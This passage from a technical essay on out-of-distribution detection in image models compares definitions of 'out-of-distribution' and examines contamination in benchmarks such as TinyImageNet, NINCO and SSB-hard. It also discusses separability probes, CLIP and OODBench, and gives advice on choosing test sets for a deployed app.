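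INP-Former, a more recent detector, looks more robust. It reconstructs each image from a few prototypes of normal appearance. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) measured how its results changed from regular lighting to four other conditions, using one model with a single prototype and one with six. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Lighting | AUROC, one prototype | AUROC, six | AU-PRO, one prototype | AU-PRO, six |
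|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Shift 1 | −5.1 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Shift 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
| Shift 3 | −6.7 | −2.5 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

With six prototypes, the model lost little of its ability to pick out defective parts but more of its ability to locate the defects. We can infer little about false alarms from these figures, because each comparison is between good and defective parts under the same lighting. If dim light raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC wouldn't change, but a threshold set under regular lighting could reject every good part.

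The competition's measure is stricter in this respect. The competition ranks entries by pixel-level F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a threshold, so false alarms lower a detector's score.

### Is "defective" a class?

A defender of the new-class definition can reply that the label should be "intact", not "bottle", because the factory's task is to separate intact bottles from defective ones. The training set contains only intact bottles, so a cracked bottle belongs to a new class. Lighting doesn't change whether a bottle is intact, so a dimly lit bottle stays in-distribution, as the factory wants.

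This follows Ahmed and Courville's argument that context decides which differences are semantic. It also suits defects that have little to do with texture. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) describes a related dataset, MVTec LOCO AD, which separates structural defects, such as dents, from logical ones, such as a missing or misplaced part. With a logical defect, the product can be wrong even when every part in the picture is flawless, so it is natural to call that a difference in meaning.

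The worry is that the reply makes the definition too broad to exclude anything. The 73 kinds of defect in MVTec AD needn't have anything in common except that an inspector would reject them. If "whatever isn't acceptable" can be a class, so can "badly lit photograph" or "scan from another machine", and every covariate shift would then count as a semantic shift.

A written inspection standard prevents this. If the standard allows scratches of up to 1 millimetre, a bottle with a 0.8-millimetre scratch is intact and one with a 1.2-millimetre scratch is defective, regardless of the lighting or any detector's score. The definition has content again, because a detector's output can be checked against the standard and found wrong. Diagnostic criteria serve the same purpose in medicine. A collapsed lung is a recognised condition whether or not anyone included it in a training set, so "unseen disease"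 is a more definite category than "unseen defect".

So the reply saves the new-class definition where such a standard exists, but it weakens part of the definition's appeal, which was that one could check an image's correct label against the list of training labels. In a factory that list contains only "intact", and the standard alone determines what the word covers. The training photographs may not show this. If all the training bottles are flawless, a scratch of 0.8 millimetres breaks an invariant just as one of 1.2 millimetres does, and a detector that flags both has learned everything it could from the photographs.

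## Which test sets each definition allows

The definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) determines which images a detector should flag. Here, a pairing of training and test images counts as valid under a definition if nearly all the test images are OOD by that definition. The table shows whether the most common pairings are valid under each definition.

In the "statistics" column, the term means low-level properties such as brightness, colour and edge density. If it meant the whole of $p(x)$, every "no" in that column would become a "yes". Under "failures", a pairing is valid if the classifier mislabels the test images.

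| Training images | Test images | New class | Statistics | Invariants | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nine CIFAR-10 classes | The tenth class | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| One CIFAR-10 class | The other nine | Yes | No | Yes | No classifier |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ImageNet | Textures | After cleaning | Yes | Probably | After cleaning |
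| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | No | Yes | Yes | Mislabelled images only |
| Healthy scans | Diseased scans | Yes | Large changes only | Yes | No classifier |

CIFAR-100, the tenth class and ImageNet-OOD are valid tests for new classes and for failures, because no training label is correct for their images. But the images look much like the training photographs, so their low-level statistics hardly differ. They also break no simple invariant, because the kind of object already varies across the training set.

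With a single training class, every training image shows the same kind of object, so the verdict under the invariant definition changes to "yes". The new-class verdict depends on someone having named the class, since a folder of unlabelled airplane images could also stand for "vehicles". A detector trained on that folder doesn't predict labels, so there are no classification failures for it to detect.

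The verdicts for ImageNet-R in the first three columns are the opposite of those for ImageNet-OOD. Its paintings and toys belong to known classes but don't look like photographs. The classifier still labels some of them correctly, so those aren't failures. Textures gets "probably" for invariants because nearly every ImageNet photograph shows a recognisable object, and a close-up of a pattern may not. Textures needs cleaning for the other two columns because many of its pictures show training classes.

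For a detector trained on healthy scans, disease is a new class and also breaks a pattern shared by all the training scans, but early retinopathy barely changes the statistics of the whole image. A clinic that also runs a diagnostic classifier could use scans of diseases the classifier never saw in training to test whether the detector flags the classifier's errors, because every label the classifier gave those scans would be wrong.

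Failure detection also changes the in-distribution (ID) side of a test, because a failure detector should flag ordinary photographs that the classifier mislabels.

Researchers don't always build tests that match their definition. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) take a statistical view in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, under which even an unfamiliar angle on a familiar object can be OOD. But when they paired CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet, they removed the nine classes the two datasets share. Under a purely statistical definition, there is no reason to remove a class just because its name appears in both.

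### Known classes in the OOD set

Ahmed and Courville noticed dogs, cats, frogs and birds in TinyImageNet. This is an example of contamination, which occurs when a set that researchers treat as OOD contains training classes.

It limits the score of a detector that responds to classes. Suppose that a share $c$ of the OOD set is indistinguishable from ID images and that a detector is perfect on the rest. It orders every pair correctly when the OOD image comes from the clean part, and half of the pairs otherwise:

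$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\cdot 1 + c\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

With 20% contamination, the AUROC can't exceed 0.90.

This limit doesn't apply to a detector that recognises the dataset instead of the objects. Such a detector can tell a TinyImageNet dog from a CIFAR-10 dog, and it scores higher for flagging the TinyImageNet dog, even though dogs are a CIFAR-10 class. Contamination can therefore raise the score of a detector that is worse at identifying new classes above that of a better one.

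In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built the SCOOD benchmark to remove that reward. They first moved whole TinyImageNet classes to the ID side, including three kinds of cat and six breeds of dog. They then searched the remaining classes for individual images that also show a CIFAR-10 object. In total, they moved 1,207 of the 10,000 test images.

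The number of in-distribution images that contaminate a test set depends on the training labels. Yang and colleagues found 2 such images among 10,000 LSUN scenes for CIFAR-10, and 2,429 in the same set for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

On the relabelled TinyImageNet test, AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.888 for Liang and colleagues' modified softmax score and from 0.995 to 0.904 for the energy score. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images accepted by the modified softmax score rose from 0.46% on the old test to 55% on the new one. Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors are extremely sensitive to low-level differences between datasets.

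The conclusion is plausible, but relabelling may not explain the whole drop. Suppose a detector ranks every TinyImageNet image as stranger than every CIFAR-10 image and can't distinguish the moved images from the others. Its AUROC on the new test would be

$$\frac{10{,}000 \cdot 1 + 1{,}207 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}}{11{,}207} \approx 0.946$$

Relabelling alone could lower it to about 0.89 only if nearly all the moved cats and dogs scored as stranger than the rest of TinyImageNet. That seems unlikely, so the two tests probably also differ in some other way, perhaps in how the images were resized.

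### The NINCO audit

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked for the same problem in the usual OOD sets for ImageNet by inspecting 400 random images from each set and ignoring the unclear ones. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their figures. With samples this small, each share is uncertain by up to about five percentage points.

| OOD set | Images that show a training class | Highest AUROC if those look ID |
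|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% | 0.70 |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% | 0.72 |
| SSB-hard (new ImageNet-21K classes) | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-O (images that fool a ResNet-50) | 20.2% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 |

Some of the contamination is categorical, meaning that the class itself overlaps with a training class. For example, Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has "hay". The rest is incidental, meaning that the picture also happens to show something from a training class. Pictures in the "striped" class of Textures often show a zebra, and pictures of table knives often include a plate. Comparing lists of class names can't catch this kind.

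These shares depend on a strict rule that an image is OOD only if no training class appears in it, even in the background. One photograph in the audit shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges behind it. ImageNet has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes, so the photograph counts as ID. This rule suits a classifier that may name any object in view. But someone who wants to identify the animal would want the detector to flag the photograph, and for that use the table overstates the contamination.

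Cleaning the test sets changed how detectors compared. With a vision transformer, removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the share of OOD images that MSP accepted by 25.6 percentage points and the share that a Mahalanobis detector accepted by 33.2 points. Before cleaning, over 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses on Species were images that contained a training class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a clean set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, using a classifier's top five predictions as a reminder of which of ImageNet's thousand classes it might contain. More than half of NINCO's classes are species, so the set covers the animals that ImageNet-OOD leaves out.

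They recommend reporting results for each class, because an average can hide large differences. Their best detector by average accepted as in-distribution 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it often took for bagels. The seals can be told apart, since a similar network trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, recognised 92% of them.

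Contamination also affects outlier exposure. When Yang and colleagues used unfiltered TinyImageNet images as the outliers, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.9%, probably because the outliers included dogs, a CIFAR-10 class, and training on them lowered the classifier's confidence on that class. They recovered part of the loss by clustering the images and removing those that grouped with a known class from the outlier set. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that clustering still misclassifies many images. Their method sets two thresholds on the energy score and discards images that fall between them.

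### What a separability probe can settle

Inspecting thousands of images is slow, and Long and colleagues propose a test that takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Their OOD Separability Probe freezes a trained network and fits a linear classifier $h$ to its features $\phi(x)$. The classifier trains on half of the OOD set and an equal number of ID images. Separability is the AUROC of the resulting score:

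$$S = P\big(h(\phi(x_{\text{OOD}})) > h(\phi(x_{\text{ID}}))\big)$$

The probe resembles the linear oracle of Li and colleagues, but it is used to judge test sets. If separability is very high and detectors already do well, the test is too easy to rank good detectors. If separability is low, the features hardly distinguish the two sets, so no detector that uses them is likely to do well. A test is most worth keeping when separability is high but detectors do badly.

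The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| OOD set | MSP | Best of ten detectors | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.883 | 0.979 | 0.998 |
| Textures | 0.825 | 0.975 | 0.993 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.848 | 0.938 | 0.971 |
| NINCO | 0.802 | 0.852 | 0.936 |
| SSB-hard | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.968 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.786 | 0.862 | 0.987 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.807 | 0.885 | 0.964 |
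| ImageNet-V2 | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.665 |

Long and colleagues consider iNaturalist and Textures nearly solved and useful mainly as basic checks. They single out SSB-hard for more research because the gap between the best detector and the probe is large. ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs of the training classes, is close to undetectable, as it should be under the new-class definition.

The NINCO audit makes that last recommendation doubtful. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images show training classes, a detector that treated those images as ID would score at most about 0.79, and the best detector already reaches 0.772. The probe can reach 0.968 only by also separating many of the contaminated images from ImageNet photographs, so a detector that matched it would have to flag known objects. SSB-hard is worth keeping once those images are removed, and Bitterwolf and colleagues provide small cleaned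 samples of it and ten other sets.

High separability therefore doesn't show that a set contains new classes. ImageNet-C contains only known classes, yet its separability is 0.987. Long and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet brought unintended factors into the Semantic Difference Space. The features may also keep information about noise and blur that the classifier doesn't need.

A low score does not prove that the images are in-distribution either. The dogs shown to the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks were OOD even though they were nearly undetectable. The score also depends on the training labels. When Long and colleagues merged ImageNet's classes into broader ones and retrained the network, separability fell even though the test images were the same.

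A small test set can also lower the score, because the probe has fewer examples to learn from. When the probe was trained on 10% of the OOD images instead of 50%, separability fell from 0.936 to 0.899 on NINCO and from 0.665 to 0.605 on ImageNet-V2. These drops are modest, but they are a reason not to use any fixed score to separate valid tests from invalid ones.

### When nobody knows the training classes

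Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from huge collections of images and text, without a fixed list of classes. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone lists class names, and the model picks the one that best matches the image. The new-class definition can then refer to this list, so that an image is OOD if none of the names fits it. ImageNet-OOD and NINCO remain valid tests for CLIP if the list contains ImageNet's thousand names. If someone adds "donut" to the list, NINCO's donuts become in-distribution without retraining.

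The statistical and invariant definitions are harder to apply because they refer to training images that outsiders often can't inspect. Sketches are unusual for a network trained on ImageNet, but a collection of web images probably includes many. Failure detection can still be used, since it requires only the model's answer and the correct one.

Giving a model the class names doesn't make it good at detecting images that fit none of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CLIP, scored by how well images matched the class names, did worse on NINCO than classifiers trained on ImageNet.

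Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) reject class-based tests for these models in *OODBench*, arguing that the training categories are open-ended, so nobody can verify that a category is new. Under their definition, an object in an image is OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the scene or appears in an unusual form. Examples might be a small traffic sign at the edge of a street photograph, or a badly distorted sign.

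To find such objects, they used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2. Let $S(x, c)$ be a model's score for how well image $x$ matches category $c$. An object of category $c$ becomes a candidate if

$$S(x,c) < T \quad \text{or} \quad S(x,c) < \max_{c' \neq c} S(x,c')$$

The first condition means the match is weak, and the second means another category matches better. Objects that both models select form the hard part of the benchmark, and objects that only one selects form the easier part. People then checked samples of the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contains a given category. The photographs show everyday scenes and city streets.

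Most of the ten models tested, which included GPT-4o and have since been superseded, were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard part than on ordinary examples. They tended to miss objects that were present. Lin and colleagues point out that this could be dangerous in a car. Asking the models to reason step by step made some of them about 10% more accurate on the hard part.

The results show that good models fail to recognize common objects in awkward settings. But the definition is partly circular, because the benchmark consists of images that two models matched poorly, and other models trained in similar ways then performed poorly on them. The categories are ordinary and correctly named, so under the new-class definition no image in the benchmark has to count as OOD.

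*OODBench* measures whether a model answers correctly, so it tests robustness. To test failure detection with it, one could record each model's confidence and check whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones.

### Choosing the tests

A developer should first state the task, including what counts as a correct answer. They should then list the changes that could occur in use and decide whether the detector should flag or tolerate each one. Each change needs its own test set and its own result.

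Consider an app that names objects in photographs, using ImageNet's labels. Its users sometimes photograph drawings, and its camera occasionally fails.

| Change | Wanted response | Test set | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of object | Flag | ImageNet-OOD | Share flagged |
| New species | Flag | Species classes in NINCO | Share flagged, by class |
| Black or white frame | Flag | Plain synthetic images | Share flagged, by colour |
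| Drawing of a known object | Tolerate | ImageNet-R | Accuracy, and share of correct labels rejected |
| Noise or blur | Tolerate | ImageNet-C | Accuracy, and share of correct labels rejected |

Tests should report classification accuracy on images with tolerated changes, because accepting a drawing is useful only if the classifier names it correctly. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses ImageNet-A, a set of covariate-shifted photographs, to test classification.

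All the rows should use one threshold, set on ordinary ID photographs, because the app will have only one. The developer also shouldn't tune the detector on any of these sets. Shafaei and colleagues trained classifiers to separate a source dataset from one set of outliers, then tested them on outliers from a third dataset. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the datasets used for training but averaged only 68% when the outliers came from the third.

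Reporting results separately for each test set can reverse a choice between detectors. MSP and ViM did equally well on ImageNet-OOD, but ViM rejected many more of the correctly labelled renditions in ImageNet-R. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both detectors on a vision transformer, ViM accepted every plain white image and MSP rejected them all. The app should therefore use MSP. A laboratory that wants to detect any change in its images would move ImageNet-R to the "flag" rows, where ViM's higher rejection rate is an advantage, but it would need another way to catch plain white images.
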